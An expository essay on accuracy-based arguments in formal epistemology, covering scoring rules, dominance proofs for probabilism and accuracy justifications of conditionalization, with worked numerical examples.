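Suppose a reasoner will buy or sell any fraction of a ticket on a proposition at a price equal to her credence in it. A bookmaker finds the coherent point p nearest to her credences c and, for each proposition, sells her c − p tickets, or buys from her where that number is negative. Her gain at world v is (c − p)·(v − c) pounds. This equals −(p − c)·(v − p) − |p − c|², and by step 2 the first term can't be positive. So she loses at least |p − c|² pounds at every world.

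The bookmaker sells the man with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 a tenth of a ticket on rain and a tenth of a ticket on no rain. He pays £0.12, collects £0.10 and loses £0.02, which is also the gap between his Brier score of 0.52 and the 0.50 he would have scored with credences of 0.5 and 0.5. De Finetti knew that betting losses and quadratic penalties identify the same credences as incoherent. According to *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023), the agreement extends to conditional events and to every bounded, continuous, strictly proper scoring rule. The mathematics therefore gives no reason to prefer the accuracy argument to the betting argument, and any advantage must come from measuring inaccuracy instead of lost money.

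### Beyond the Brier score

The proof relied on straight-line distance, but the result does not depend on squaring. Predd and colleagues proved the theorem for every measure that adds up continuous, strictly proper scores over a finite agenda, including the logarithmic score.

Their proof works because each strictly proper rule comes with its own kind of distance. Write s(1, x) and s(0, x) for the scores of a credence x in a truth and in a falsehood. Someone with a credence of x expects to score x·s(1, x) + (1 − x)·s(0, x). Let φ(x) be that number with its sign reversed. Strict propriety makes φ strictly convex, so its graph curves upwards like a bowl. The Bregman divergence is then

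d(y, x) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x),

which is the height of the curve at y above the tangent line drawn at x. It also has a meaning in terms of accuracy, because someone with a credence of y expects a credence of x to score d(y, x) worse than her own. For the quadratic rule, φ(x) = x² − x and the divergence is (y − x)², which is the square of ordinary distance. For the logarithmic rule it is y ln(y/x) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − x)).

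If certainty in a truth scores 0, the inaccuracy of c at a world v is the sum of these divergences over the agenda, D(v, c). Let p be the point in the hull with the lowest D(p, c). The argument about walking from p towards v still works, and the result is

D(v, c) ≥ D(v, p) + D(p, c).

So p dominates c, as before. Rules with infinite penalties need an extra step, which Predd and colleagues supply. For Joyce's credences of 0.6 and 0.2, the nearest coherent credences under the logarithmic rule are about 0.71 and 0.29, rather than 0.7 and 0.3. Moving to these credences lowers the score from 0.734 to 0.685 if X is true and from 2.526 to 2.476 if X is false.

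The theorem allows a different rule for each proposition, so someone can count errors about physics more heavily than errors about the number of blades of grass on her lawn. But she can't let the weights depend on which world is actual. Ben Levinstein argues that they sometimes should, because propositions about a certain person's well-being matter a great deal in worlds where you meet that person and fall in love, and hardly matter in worlds where you never meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his finding that strict propriety and the dominance argument both fail with such weights.

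Suppose we measure inaccuracy by squared error, with a weight of 0.9 on errors about true propositions and 0.1 on errors about false ones. Credences of 1 in both X and not-X then receive a total penalty of 0.1 whether or not X is true, while credences of 0.5 in each receive 0.25. The contradictory credences therefore do better in every case. A defender can reply that the measure should include only accuracy, not importance. This is a reasonable reply for a veritist, but it commits her to saying that the importance of a subject doesn't affect how well someone's beliefs about it are doing.

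### Doing without additivity

An additive measure scores each credence separately and sums the scores, so it doesn't account for how the credences fit together, which might be part of what makes them accurate. Pettigrew therefore tried to prove the theorem for all continuous, strictly proper measures, additive or not. His proof had a gap, but Michael Nielsen and Alexander Pruss found correct proofs by different methods at about the same time.

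In *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*, Pruss (2021) works with the geometry of scores instead of the geometry of credences. Each world has its own axis, and each set of credences corresponds to the point whose coordinates are its scores at those worlds. For an incoherent set at point z, Pruss considers the region of points that are better than z at every world.

If no mixture of coherent scores lay in that region, a flat surface would separate the mixtures from the region. The tilt of this surface would give a weight to each world, and so a probability function. Someone with that probability function would expect the incoherent set to be at least as accurate as her own credences, which strict propriety rules out. So some mixture of coherent scores is better than z at every world. Continuity then guarantees a single coherent set that does at least as well as the mixture at every world.

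If a strictly proper scoring rule isn't continuous, an incoherent set of credences can avoid being dominated. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021), Pruss constructs a strictly proper rule for two worlds that jumps at a credence of 1/2. If we convert it so that lower scores are better, every coherent set scores at least 1.29 at one of the worlds. We can let an incoherent set score 0.8 at both worlds without violating strict propriety, because everyone with coherent credences still expects a lower score from her own. The margin is smallest for someone with a credence of 1/2, who expects 0.793. No coherent set dominates the incoherent one, because the scores needed to do so fall in the gap left by the jump.

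It is hard to believe that this rule measures accuracy, because the slightest move from a credence of 1/2 in the right direction would cut someone's inaccuracy at one of the worlds by a whole point. Pruss also shows that the theorem survives milder discontinuities, such as an added penalty for giving zero credence to the actual world. So continuity, or something slightly weaker, is one of the safer premises in the argument.

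### Why the argument needs the converse

If coherent credences were dominated too, incoherent ones would be no worse. This happens in the three-ticket lottery under the absolute-value rule, but strictly proper rules prevent it. Suppose someone has coherent credences c, and different credences g are at least as accurate at every world. Then g's expected inaccuracy, weighted by her own probabilities, is no higher than c's. But strict propriety means that she expects c to be less inaccurate than any other credences, so no such g exists.

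The argument seems to need the converse too, because having dominated credences may not be enough to make someone irrational. Nielsen (2022), in *Accuracy and Probabilism in Infinite Domains*, discusses an example of Pettigrew's that supports this. Suppose each available set of credences has a positive score that is the same at every world, and for each set there is another with a lower score. Then whatever someone believes, she could have done better. It would be harsh to call her irrational for that, since she had no way to avoid it.

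The usual remedy is a weaker rule of choice. It forbids someone to hold a set of credences only if another set dominates it and nothing even weakly dominates that other set. (One set weakly dominates another if it is at least as accurate at every world and more accurate at some.) The encyclopedia calls this rule Undominated Dominance, and the argument for probabilism then runs as follows:

1. Every legitimate measure of inaccuracy is continuous and strictly proper.
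2. Undominated Dominance is a requirement of rationality.
3. On any such measure, some coherent set dominates each incoherent set, and nothing even weakly dominates a coherent set.
4. So rational credences are coherent.

The rule of choice makes sense only if three conditions hold, each of which can fail: holding a credence doesn't change which world is actual, the rival credences cover the same propositions, and the reasoner knows which worlds are logically possible.

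A coherent reasoner can still score worse than an incoherent one. If it stays dry, the incoherent man's score of 0.52 is far better than the 1.62 of Ana's coherent colleague. But he can't defend his credences as a reasonable gamble, because he could have held others that score better whether or not it rains.

### Infinitely many propositions

All of this assumed a finite agenda. But scientists routinely use probability functions over infinitely many propositions, such as propositions about the exact value of a physical quantity, and it would be odd if nobody could rationally adopt those functions as their credences. Nielsen points out that de Finetti's Dutch book argument already covers infinite agendas. If accuracy arguments don't cover them too, they can't replace the betting arguments they were supposed to improve on.

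Kelley (2020), in *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets*, studies agendas whose propositions can be listed in an endless sequence, and measures inaccuracy by an infinite sum. She proves that every incoherent set of credences is at least weakly dominated by some coherent set, and strictly dominated if its own score is finite at every world. But coherent credences can be dominated too. Suppose someone will announce a whole number, and for each N the agenda contains the proposition that the number is at least N. A reasoner has a credence of 1/√(N + 1) in each, which is coherent. If the number is w, every proposition with N above w is false, and the squares of her credences in these add 1/(w + 2) + 1/(w + 3) + … to her score, which is therefore infinite. A dogmatist who is certain, without any basis, that the number is 0 makes only w errors, each of size 1, and scores w. His credences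 therefore dominate hers, even though hers are cautious and coherent.

One can avoid this by giving later propositions less weight. Sean Walsh multiplies the first proposition's score by 1/2, the second's by 1/4, and so on, which keeps every total finite, and he proves both halves of the theorem for this measure. But the tenth proposition then counts 1/512 as much as the first, and nothing about accuracy determines which proposition should come first, so anyone who uses Walsh's measure needs some other reason for the order.

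Nielsen's own theorem applies to agendas of any size, but its premises cannot all be met for some agendas. If there are infinitely many worlds and the agenda contains every set of them, there are more probability functions than ways to assign a score to each world. Two different probability functions must then have the same score in every world, so no measure on that agenda is strictly proper.

Nielsen therefore uses a weaker condition, under which coherent people may expect other coherent credences to be as accurate as their own but must expect all incoherent credences to be less accurate. He also requires the measure to be continuous over the coherent credences, and each coherent set's scores to stay below some limit. He derives both the theorem and its converse from these conditions.

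One measure that meets these conditions gives every coherent set a score of 0 and every incoherent set a score of 1, which has nothing to do with accuracy. Nielsen mentions it himself, along with a less trivial example from Pruss, and admits that he has no principled defence of the limit on scores, which is a technical assumption. He also takes seriously the complaint that his main condition is biased towards probabilism. Joyce's reason for strict propriety would not remove that suspicion, since someone who expects another set to be only as accurate as her own has no reason to switch. So the justification is weaker for infinite agendas, even though the mathematics extends to them. Coherence follows from premises about accuracy when the agenda is finite, but for the largest infinite agendas the premises already include a preference for coherence.

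### Other logics

The hull depends on the logic, because the logic determines its corners. Robbie Williams has worked out what follows for nonclassical logics. In strong Kleene logic, a proposition can be true, false or neither, and Williams argues that the ideal credence in a proposition that is neither is 0. If X is neither, not-X is too, so the ideal credence in both is 0. This adds the corner (0, 0) to the two we had before.

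The hull for X and not-X then grows from a line segment into a triangle that contains every pair of credences adding up to 1 or less. Credences of 0.4 and 0.4 lie inside it, so nothing dominates them, while credences of 0.6 and 0.6 remain outside. In general, the undominated credences are those that satisfy a version of the probability axioms that uses the new logic's notion of consequence instead of the classical one. Accuracy arguments can thus support a probability theory for each of these logics, but they don't show which logic is correct.

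### Bronfman's objection

Premise 1 allows many measures, and which credences count as better than an incoherent reasoner's can depend on the measure. Aaron Bronfman raised this problem in unpublished work. The man with credences of 0.6 in X and 0.6 in not-X can be scored with three weighted versions of the Brier score. All are continuous and strictly proper, so for each there are coherent credences that dominate his. The table shows where these credences lie.

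| Weights on errors about X and not-X | Coherent credences in X that dominate his |
|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.576 to 0.583 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.490 to 0.510 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.417 to 0.424 |

The ranges don't overlap. Suppose he moves to 0.58 in X and 0.42 in not-X. With the weights in the top row, this lowers his inaccuracy from 0.18 to 0.176 if X is true and from 0.34 to 0.336 if X is false. With the weights in the bottom row, it raises his inaccuracy from 0.18 to 0.336 if X is false. No credences, coherent or incoherent, dominate his on both measures. If both measures are legitimate and neither is privileged, he might reasonably keep his credences. A patient could be in the same position if two doctors agreed that her present drug was not the best, but each thought the other's alternative was worse than her present drug.

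The measures that people actually use needn't disagree. For Joyce's credences of 0.6 and 0.2, the Brier score and the logarithmic rule both count coherent credences as improvements if the credence in X is between about 0.693 and 0.707. If X and not-X get the same weight and the rule treats truth and falsehood symmetrically, then 0.5 and 0.5 always dominate 0.6 and 0.6. So a defender could try to narrow the class of legitimate measures. But we found no good argument for a single measure in the last section, and the weights that give credit for near misses widen the class further.

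Joyce's 1998 paper contains the beginnings of a different reply. He allows that accuracy may be a vague concept, and he treats each legitimate measure as one way of making it precise. A claim that uses a vague concept is true if it is true on every way of making the concept precise. On every measure, some coherent credences are more accurate than the man's whatever happens. So it is true that the man's credences are less accurate than they could be, even though it isn't true of any particular alternative that it is more accurate.

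This reply supports premise 2 only if a rational person must give up credences that some alternative is certain to beat, even when nobody can say which alternative. The patient's case suggests that this is too demanding, since she knows that a better drug exists but no available switch is clearly an improvement. The defender has a stronger argument if each reasoner has her own measure. The man then has a definite alternative that dominates his credences by his own standard, and he can't excuse himself by appealing to other people's standards. But the argument then starts from how a particular reasoner values different errors, so it is less obvious that it avoids relying on anything like a utility.

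### When the evidence fixes one of the credences

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson have a different worry. Suppose a woman knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads. She has a credence of 0.7 in heads, which seems to be exactly what her evidence supports, and 0.6 in tails. Her Brier score is 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 if the coin lands heads and 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65 if it lands tails.

Suppose she keeps her credence of 0.7 in heads and changes her credence in tails to y. To improve her score if the coin lands heads, she needs 0.09 + y² to be below 0.45, so y must be below 0.6. To improve it if the coin lands tails, she needs 0.49 + (1 − y)² to be below 0.65, so y must be above 0.6, and no value of y improves her score in both cases. The coherent credences that dominate hers put heads between 0.526 and 0.570, which contradicts what she knows about the coin. The nearest to hers are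 0.55 and 0.45, with scores of 0.405 if the coin lands heads and 0.605 if it lands tails. The credences she ought to have are surely 0.7 and 0.3, but these don't dominate hers, because they score 0.98 if the coin lands tails.

The same holds for any additive, strictly proper measure, not just the Brier score. Raising a single credence makes it more accurate if the proposition is true and less accurate if it is false, and lowering it does the reverse. So if a proposition could be either true or false, changing only the credence in it cannot produce a set that dominates the original incoherent one.

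The woman's credence in tails doesn't match her evidence. Chances obey the probability axioms, so if the chance of heads is 0.7, the chance of tails is 0.3, and she can work this out. This explains why her credences look wrong, but it relies on evidence about chances rather than on dominance. It leaves open what the dominance argument contributes if all the credences that dominate hers are forbidden for another reason. According to Undominated Dominance, she should give up her credences because 0.55 and 0.45 are available, even though she must not adopt them.

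Pettigrew has a theorem that goes further. He compares credences by their expected inaccuracy according to each chance function that the evidence leaves open, instead of by their inaccuracy at each world. The woman knows the chances, so only one comparison matters:

- 0.7 and 0.6 have an expected score of 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.51.
- 0.55 and 0.45 have an expected score of 0.7 × 0.405 + 0.3 × 0.605 = 0.465.
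- 0.7 and 0.3 have an expected score of 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42.

The credences that fit the evidence now have higher expected accuracy than both the others. In general, suppose each possible chance function assigns probability 1 to its being the true one. Then for any credences that violate probabilism or the Principal Principle, some credences that satisfy both have higher expected accuracy under every possible chance function. This removes the conflict between accuracy and the evidence in the coin case. It also requires a new rule of choice, under which a reasoner must reject an option if some suitable alternative ranks above it under every possible chance function. As noted in the encyclopedia, the theorem doesn't explain why a reasoner should defer to chances in this way.

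Evidence that doesn't concern chances is harder to handle. An evidentialist might hold that some testimony supports X to degree 0.7 and not-X to degree 0.6, and that a rational person's credences should match. Pettigrew's theorem doesn't apply to her case, because she doesn't claim to know any chances. A veritist will answer that evidence matters only as a guide to the truth, so it can't justify credences that are certain to be further from the truth than they need be. Nielsen mentions another view, also from Pettigrew, that respecting the evidence may be a separate requirement, but accuracy takes priority when the two conflict. Either answer would defeat the evidentialist, but each assumes that accuracy matters more than matching the evidence, which she denies.

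## Does accuracy also require updating by conditionalization?

Someone can have coherent credences in the evening, see the barometer fall, and have different coherent credences the next morning that don't reflect the barometer's fall. No alternative dominates either set, so the accuracy argument for probabilism doesn't rule out either. To defend conditionalization on grounds of accuracy, we must compare ways of getting from one set of credences to the next.

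### A doctor waiting for a test result

A doctor thinks her patient may have an infection (X). Tomorrow a laboratory will tell her whether a test was positive (E) or negative. Her credence is 0.4 that the patient is infected and the test is positive, 0.1 that he is healthy and the test is positive, 0.1 that he is infected and the test is negative, and 0.4 that he is healthy and the test is negative. Her credence in infection is therefore 0.5, and so is her credence in a positive test. If she conditionalizes, her credence in infection will rise to 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 after a positive result and fall to 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 after a negative one.

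The table compares this plan with two others. Each entry is the quadratic score of the credence in infection she would have under that plan.

| World | Her credence now | Conditionalize (0.8 or 0.2) | Move less (0.7 or 0.3) | Stay at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected, positive | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Healthy, positive | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Infected, negative | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
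| Healthy, negative | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Expected score | | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Conditionalizing has the lowest expected inaccuracy by her present credences. Plans to overreact also do worse, with an expected score of 0.17 for moving to 0.9 or 0.1 and 0.20 for becoming certain. But conditionalizing doesn't dominate the other plans, because if the test misleads her, she will score 0.64 and would have done better to ignore it.

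A plan to have a credence of 1 if the patient is infected and 0 if he is healthy would score 0 in every world, but she can't follow it. The comparison therefore includes only plans that assign the same credences in any two worlds where she gets the same evidence.

### Greaves and Wallace's theorem

The example is an instance of a theorem from Greaves and Wallace (2006), *Justifying conditionalisation*. The theorem concerns someone with coherent credences who knows that she will learn only which member of a partition is true. A partition is a set of propositions exactly one of which must be true, such as "the test is positive" and "the test is negative". If the inaccuracy measure is strictly proper, the available plans with the least expected inaccuracy, calculated with her present credences, are exactly the conditionalizing ones.

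In *Bayesian epistemology III*, Pettigrew (2012) proves this separately for each cell of the partition. Here c is her present credences (her prior), a_i is the credences her plan recommends if she learns E_i, and I(a, w) is the inaccuracy of a at world w.

1. The plan's expected inaccuracy is a sum over worlds, and we can group the worlds by cell. The cell E_i contributes the sum of c(w) × I(a_i, w) over the worlds w in E_i.
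2. What she plans to believe after learning E_i has no effect on the contributions of the other cells. So she can minimize the total by minimizing each contribution separately.
3. Within the cell, c(w) = c(E_i) × c(w | E_i). The contribution is therefore c(E_i) times the inaccuracy that someone with the conditional credences c(· | E_i) would expect from a_i. Those conditional credences are coherent, so by strict propriety the only minimum is at a_i = c(· | E_i).

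In the doctor's case, a plan to move to x after a positive result contributes 0.5 × [0.8(1 − x)² + 0.2x²] to her expected inaccuracy, which equals 0.5 × [0.16 + (x − 0.8)²]. Moving to 0.7 instead of 0.8 adds 0.005 to that total in each cell, which accounts for the difference between 0.16 and 0.17. If her credence in a cell is zero, that cell contributes nothing, so the theorem allows any plan for it.

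Peter Brown had published a practical version of this argument in 1976, with almost the same proof. He valued a plan by the utility of the actions it would lead to. Suppose that treating an infected patient gains 1, treating a healthy one loses 3, and doing nothing counts as 0. With a credence of 0.8 the doctor expects treatment to gain 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so she treats. With a credence of 0.7 she expects it to lose 0.2, so she doesn't. By her prior, the more cautious plan therefore has an expected utility 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 lower. But if treating a healthy patient lost only 1, both plans would lead her to treat after a positive result and not after a negative one, so they would have the same expected utility. Brown's theorem guarantees only that, for each rival plan, conditionalizing does better on some set of options. The accuracy version can rank the plans even if the doctor never has to decide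 anything.

### Why trust the prior?

The theorem supports a norm only if a rational person must minimize expected inaccuracy, calculated from her prior. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, ask what gives the prior this authority. If its authority comes from being uniquely supported by the evidence, the argument covers only people whose priors have such support. If it comes from being her own prior, then choosing a plan she expects to do worse is foolish by her own standards but not inconsistent, since the plan could still turn out better, just as a lottery ticket can win.

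They instead evaluate the prior and the plan as a pair. The pair's inaccuracy at a world is the prior's inaccuracy there plus the inaccuracy of the credences that the plan recommends there. They prove that if the measure is additive, continuous and strictly proper, then for every pair that doesn't conditionalize, some conditionalizing pair is less inaccurate at every world.

To keep the sums short, we can score the doctor who plans to move only to 0.7 or 0.3 on her present credences in the four worlds and her later credence in infection. A second doctor has present credences of 0.375, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.375 in the same worlds and plans to move to 0.75 or 0.25, as conditionalization on those credences requires.

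| | First doctor (now + later) | Second doctor (now + later) |
|---|---|---|
| The test is right | 0.54 + 0.09 = 0.63 | 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625 |
| The test misleads | 1.14 + 0.49 = 1.63 | 1.0625 + 0.5625 = 1.625 |

The second doctor is less inaccurate by 0.005 in either case. The first doctor's present credences and the credences she plans to adopt are each coherent, so only their combination is defective.

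For the Brier score, the proof adapts de Finetti's geometry. We write the prior and all the planned credences as one long list of numbers, which is a point in space. For each world, we make a target point by changing the prior, and the credences planned for the evidence at that world, into the truth values. The credences planned for other evidence stay as they are. Suppose the pair's point is a weighted average of these targets. The weights must then be the prior's credences in the worlds, and the planned credence in X must satisfy

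a_i(X) = (1 − c(E_i)) × a_i(X) + c(X and E_i).

This simplifies to c(E_i) × a_i(X) = c(X and E_i), which is the formula for conditionalization. So the pairs inside the hull of their own targets are exactly those with a coherent prior and a conditionalizing plan. If a pair lies outside the hull, the nearest point in the hull is closer to every target than the pair is, and therefore less inaccurate at every world.

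That nearest point may not conditionalize either. For the first doctor, it combines a plan to move to about 0.733 with a prior that would give 0.767 by conditionalization. Pettigrew and Briggs repeat the step, infinitely often if necessary. We can instead choose, from all the pairs that are at least as accurate as the first improvement at every world, one with the lowest total inaccuracy over the worlds. No other pair can dominate it, so it must conditionalize.

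### Nielsen's correction

Pettigrew and Briggs also claimed that nothing even weakly dominates a coherent, conditionalizing pair. Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, found a counterexample, which we can illustrate with a lost key. A man has a credence of 0 that the key is in the car, 1/2 that it is in the hall and 1/2 that it is in the kitchen. He is about to look in the car, and plans to become certain that the key is in the hall if he finds it in the car. This plan still counts as conditionalizing, because both sides of the formula are zero when his prior credence in the evidence is zero. If the key is in the car, his later credences in the eight propositions built from the three possibilities have a Brier score of 4. A plan to believe what he finds would score 0 in that case and the same as his plan if the key is in the hall or the kitchen.

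The mistake matters because Undominated Dominance requires a better alternative that nothing even weakly dominates. Nielsen repairs the argument by considering plans that always give full credence to whatever the person learns. He proves that nothing even weakly dominates a coherent, conditionalizing pair with such a plan, and that each pair that has an incoherent prior or fails to conditionalize is dominated by some pair of this kind. A single theorem therefore supports both probabilism and planning to conditionalize.

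### The cost of adding up scores

The dominance argument adds up inaccuracy across times, though it doesn't take expectations from the prior. If the test is right, the second doctor is less accurate than the first now, by 0.0225, and more accurate later, by 0.0275. If the test misleads, she is more accurate now, by 0.0775, and less accurate later, by 0.0725. Her total inaccuracy is lower in both cases only because accuracy at one time can make up for inaccuracy at another. Pettigrew and Briggs allow the two times to have different weights, as long as they are positive and the same at every world. But someone who thinks that accuracy now can't compensate for inaccuracy tomorrow will reject the sum, and Pettigrew and Briggs admit that they don't know how to settle this dispute.

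One could reply that the doctor has both the prior and the plan this evening, so the sum combines two of her present attitudes. This avoids comparing accuracy at different times, but it requires a reason to trade the accuracy of a belief against the accuracy of a plan. Someone with no such reason could treat the two kinds of accuracy as separate goals, and on that view the first doctor isn't dominated.

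Dominance also doesn't determine which half of her pair the first doctor should change. If she keeps her prior and adopts the plan that fits it, moving to 0.8 or 0.2, her total falls to 0.58 if the test is right but rises to 1.78 if it misleads, so the new pair doesn't dominate her present one. Pettigrew and Briggs accept that their norm forbids only the combination of a prior with a plan that doesn't fit it, whereas Greaves and Wallace start from a particular prior and derive the plan its owner should adopt. If hospital records establish the doctor's prior, she should clearly keep it and change the plan, but only the expected-accuracy argument supports that choice.

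### Following through

Both theorems concern plans made before the evidence arrives. Suppose the doctor plans to adopt 0.8 after a positive result, but adopts 0.7 when she sees one. Her new credences are coherent, so on a strictly proper measure she now expects them to be more accurate than any others. The plan to adopt 0.8 was best by her earlier credences, but she no longer has those, and she formed them before she saw the result.

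One remedy is a principle that Sarah Paul calls Diachronic Continence, which forbids abandoning a plan unless something happens that the planner didn't allow for. Pettigrew and Briggs describe a man who buys cinema tickets on Saturday morning, then changes his mind and sells them that afternoon at a small loss. He would have more money if he had done neither, but they see nothing irrational in the change. They therefore deny that their argument requires the doctor to follow her old credences, though they think it shows that her earlier and later credences should fit together. But the cinema case seems to count against this weaker claim too, since they excuse the man even though his two choices don't fit together.

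Other philosophers apply the prior after the evidence has come in. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, derive conditionalization from a norm of minimizing inaccuracy. Their method takes the expectation only over worlds where the evidence is true. After a positive result, the doctor chooses the x that minimizes

0.4(1 − x)² + 0.1x²,

which is 0.8. If she had kept all four worlds, she would have minimized 0.5(1 − x)² + 0.5x² and stayed at 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* proves the general result, which is in effect the cell-by-cell argument with a single cell.

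Dmitri Gallow keeps all the worlds but changes the accuracy measure. Once the doctor has seen a positive result, every credence gets the same neutral score k at the worlds where the test is negative. She then minimizes 0.4(1 − x)² + 0.1x² + 0.5k and again gets 0.8, because the last term doesn't depend on x.

Both proposals yield a norm about what to believe after receiving the evidence, but they rely on the old weights of 0.4 and 0.1. Someone who has changed her mind about how reliable the test is will reject those weights, and neither calculation gives her a reason to restore them. The proposals are more convincing for someone who has learned the test result and has had no other reason to reconsider.

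### More than one permitted response

In *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, Pettigrew (2019) points out another assumption, that a plan specifies exactly one response to each piece of evidence. He describes a meteorologist who knows that a hurricane has hit one of four towns. Her credence is 0.6 in Panama City and 0.2 in Pensacola, both in Florida, and she divides the remaining 0.2 between two towns outside Florida. If she learns that the hurricane hit Florida, conditionalization gives her a credence of 0.75 in Panama City. Suppose her plan instead permits either 0.7 or 0.8.

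If we score this plan by averaging the scores of its two permitted responses, conditionalizing is better. Given that the hurricane hit Florida, she expects the quadratic score of her credence in Panama City to be 0.1875 if she conditionalizes and 0.19 on average if she doesn't. But we could treat her response as part of the world. She might think that her two responses are equally likely, and that the hurricane hit Panama City in 80 per cent of the cases where she would adopt 0.8 and 70 per cent of those where she would adopt 0.7. Then her expected score is (0.16 + 0.21) / 2 = 0.185, which is better than the 0.1875 she expects from conditionalizing on the news alone.

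Pettigrew doesn't see what would make this way of scoring illegitimate, although it looks like cheating because the reasoner is treating her own reaction as a clue to where the hurricane landed. If it is permissible, the theorems don't rule out her plan. A Bayesian who lets people start from almost any coherent prior can't easily forbid these opinions about her own reactions.

### Evidence that doesn't form a partition

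Suppose a woman is about to turn on the radio. Her credence that it is raining in Singapore is 0.5. She thinks that if it is raining, there is a 0.5 chance that she will learn this from the radio, and that otherwise she will learn nothing new. We can treat learning nothing new as learning a tautology. The two propositions she might learn don't form a partition, because both are true if it is raining.

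If she learns nothing and conditionalizes on the tautology, her credence in rain stays at 0.5. But she can do better by taking into account that she learned nothing. Her prior credence was 0.25 that it would rain without her hearing about it and 0.5 that it would stay dry, so her credence in rain should fall to 1/3. This change lowers her plan's expected score from 0.188 to 0.167.

The radio example, apart from its numbers, comes from Schoenfield's *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy* (2017). She proves that, in general, the best plan on learning P is to conditionalize on the proposition that one has learned P. If the propositions a person might learn form a partition, and she is certain that whatever she learns will be true, then she is certain that P is true exactly when she learns P. Conditionalizing on P then gives the same result as conditionalizing on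 having learned P, so Greaves and Wallace's theorem is a special case of Schoenfield's.

A defender of the usual rule might say that the woman really learns something about her own experience, such as that she heard no report. Schoenfield doubts that redescribing the evidence this way will always produce a partition, because the woman might fail to notice a feature of her experience, such as the newsreader's accent, even though she could have learned about it.

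Schoenfield's rule implies that anyone who learns P must become certain that they learned P. Suppose a man looks at a distant thermometer. If the temperature is 20 degrees, he learns only that it is between 19 and 21, and if it is 21, he learns only that it is between 20 and 22. Suppose it is 20 and he knows how his eyesight works. According to Schoenfield's rule, he should become certain that what he learned was "between 19 and 21", and infer that the temperature is exactly 20, even though a blurry glimpse shouldn't justify such a precise conclusion.

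Aaron Bronfman has suggested considering only plans that the person can competently carry out. Schoenfield replies that the relevant abilities are hard to pin down. A mother might reasonably but wrongly believe that she could never stop thinking her child is the best player on the team, and it would be absurd if this belief made it rational for her to go on thinking so. Schoenfield also argues that her own rule is just another operation on what the reasoner has learned, and that an ideal reasoner has no limits on how well she processes information. This reply seems inadequate in the thermometer case, because the man's difficulty is that his evidence doesn't tell him which evidence he has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gallow has the same worry about such cases. He describes which plans are genuinely available in them and works out which of these has the highest expected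 accuracy.

### False and uncertain evidence

The standard theorems also assume that whatever someone becomes certain of is true. Michael Rescorla pointed this out and offered a Dutch book argument that doesn't need the assumption. Pettigrew (2020) extends the accuracy argument in the same way, supporting Bas van Fraassen's principle that a prior should be a weighted average of the credences its owner might later have. If it isn't, some alternative prior and alternative later credences have a lower total inaccuracy at every world, whichever of the possible later credences she ends up with. This includes cases where the laboratory sends the doctor the wrong result.

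Conditionalization follows if, for each member of the partition, exactly one possible set of later credences assigns it credence 1. Suppose the doctor will become certain either that the test was positive or that it was negative. Her prior credence in a positive test is 0.5, so each set of later credences must have weight 0.5 in the average. If her credence in infection after a positive result is x, then 0.5x must equal 0.4, her prior credence in infection and a positive test together. So x must be 0.8.

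Evidence that leaves a reasoner uncertain is harder to handle. Suppose the doctor glimpses the result in poor light and becomes 60 per cent confident that it was positive. Richard Jeffrey's rule averages the two conditional credences, which gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 for infection. Leitgeb and Pettigrew's method instead selects the credences with the highest expected accuracy, calculated from her prior, among those that give the positive result 0.6.

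With the Brier score, this method changes her credence in every world in a cell by the same amount. Her credences in the two worlds where the test is positive rise from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.45 and 0.15, and her credences in the two where it is negative fall from 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.05 and 0.35. Her credence in infection therefore stays at 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. This is hard to accept, because she has become more confident that the test was positive.

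Ben Levinstein takes the conflict with Jeffrey's rule as a reason to reject the Brier score. But according to the encyclopedia, Pettigrew proved that no additive, strictly proper score yields Jeffrey's rule by this method, so the method seems to be at fault. Jason Konek has a better idea. After the glimpse, the doctor can point to the experience and think "I learned that". She can add this proposition to her agenda and ask how likely the experience would have been in each world. If it was one and a half times as likely after a positive test as after a negative one, and infection made no further difference, conditionalizing on the proposition gives her a credence of 0.6 in a positive test and 0.56 in infection. This agrees with Jeffrey's rule, but it requires opinions about an experience that she couldn't have described beforehand and so couldn't have included in a plan.

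### Caring about risk

Some decision theorists think it is rational to give bad outcomes more weight than their probability. In one version of Lara Buchak's theory, which allows this, a person starts from the worst outcome and multiplies each possible improvement by the square of the probability of getting at least that much. If the doctor conditionalizes, she will score 0.64 at worst and has a 0.8 chance of scoring 0.04, so her risk-weighted score is 0.64 − 0.8² × 0.60 = 0.256. If she moves only to 0.7 or 0.3, it is 0.49 − 0.8² × 0.40 = 0.234. She prefers this more cautious plan because it has the lower score.

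The quadratic score isn't a fair test, because someone who chooses this way and has a credence of 0.8 would want a less extreme credence even if no evidence were coming. Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow therefore replace strict propriety with a version adapted to risk. They find that the best plan is still to follow an updating rule other than conditionalization. The cell-by-cell proof fails because an outcome's weight now depends on how it ranks against outcomes in other cells. If the risk-sensitive doctor instead waits for the result and then uses Leitgeb and Pettigrew's method, only one cell remains, and Campbell-Moore and Salow show that she should conditionalize. She may therefore have reason in the morning to abandon the plan that was best the evening before.

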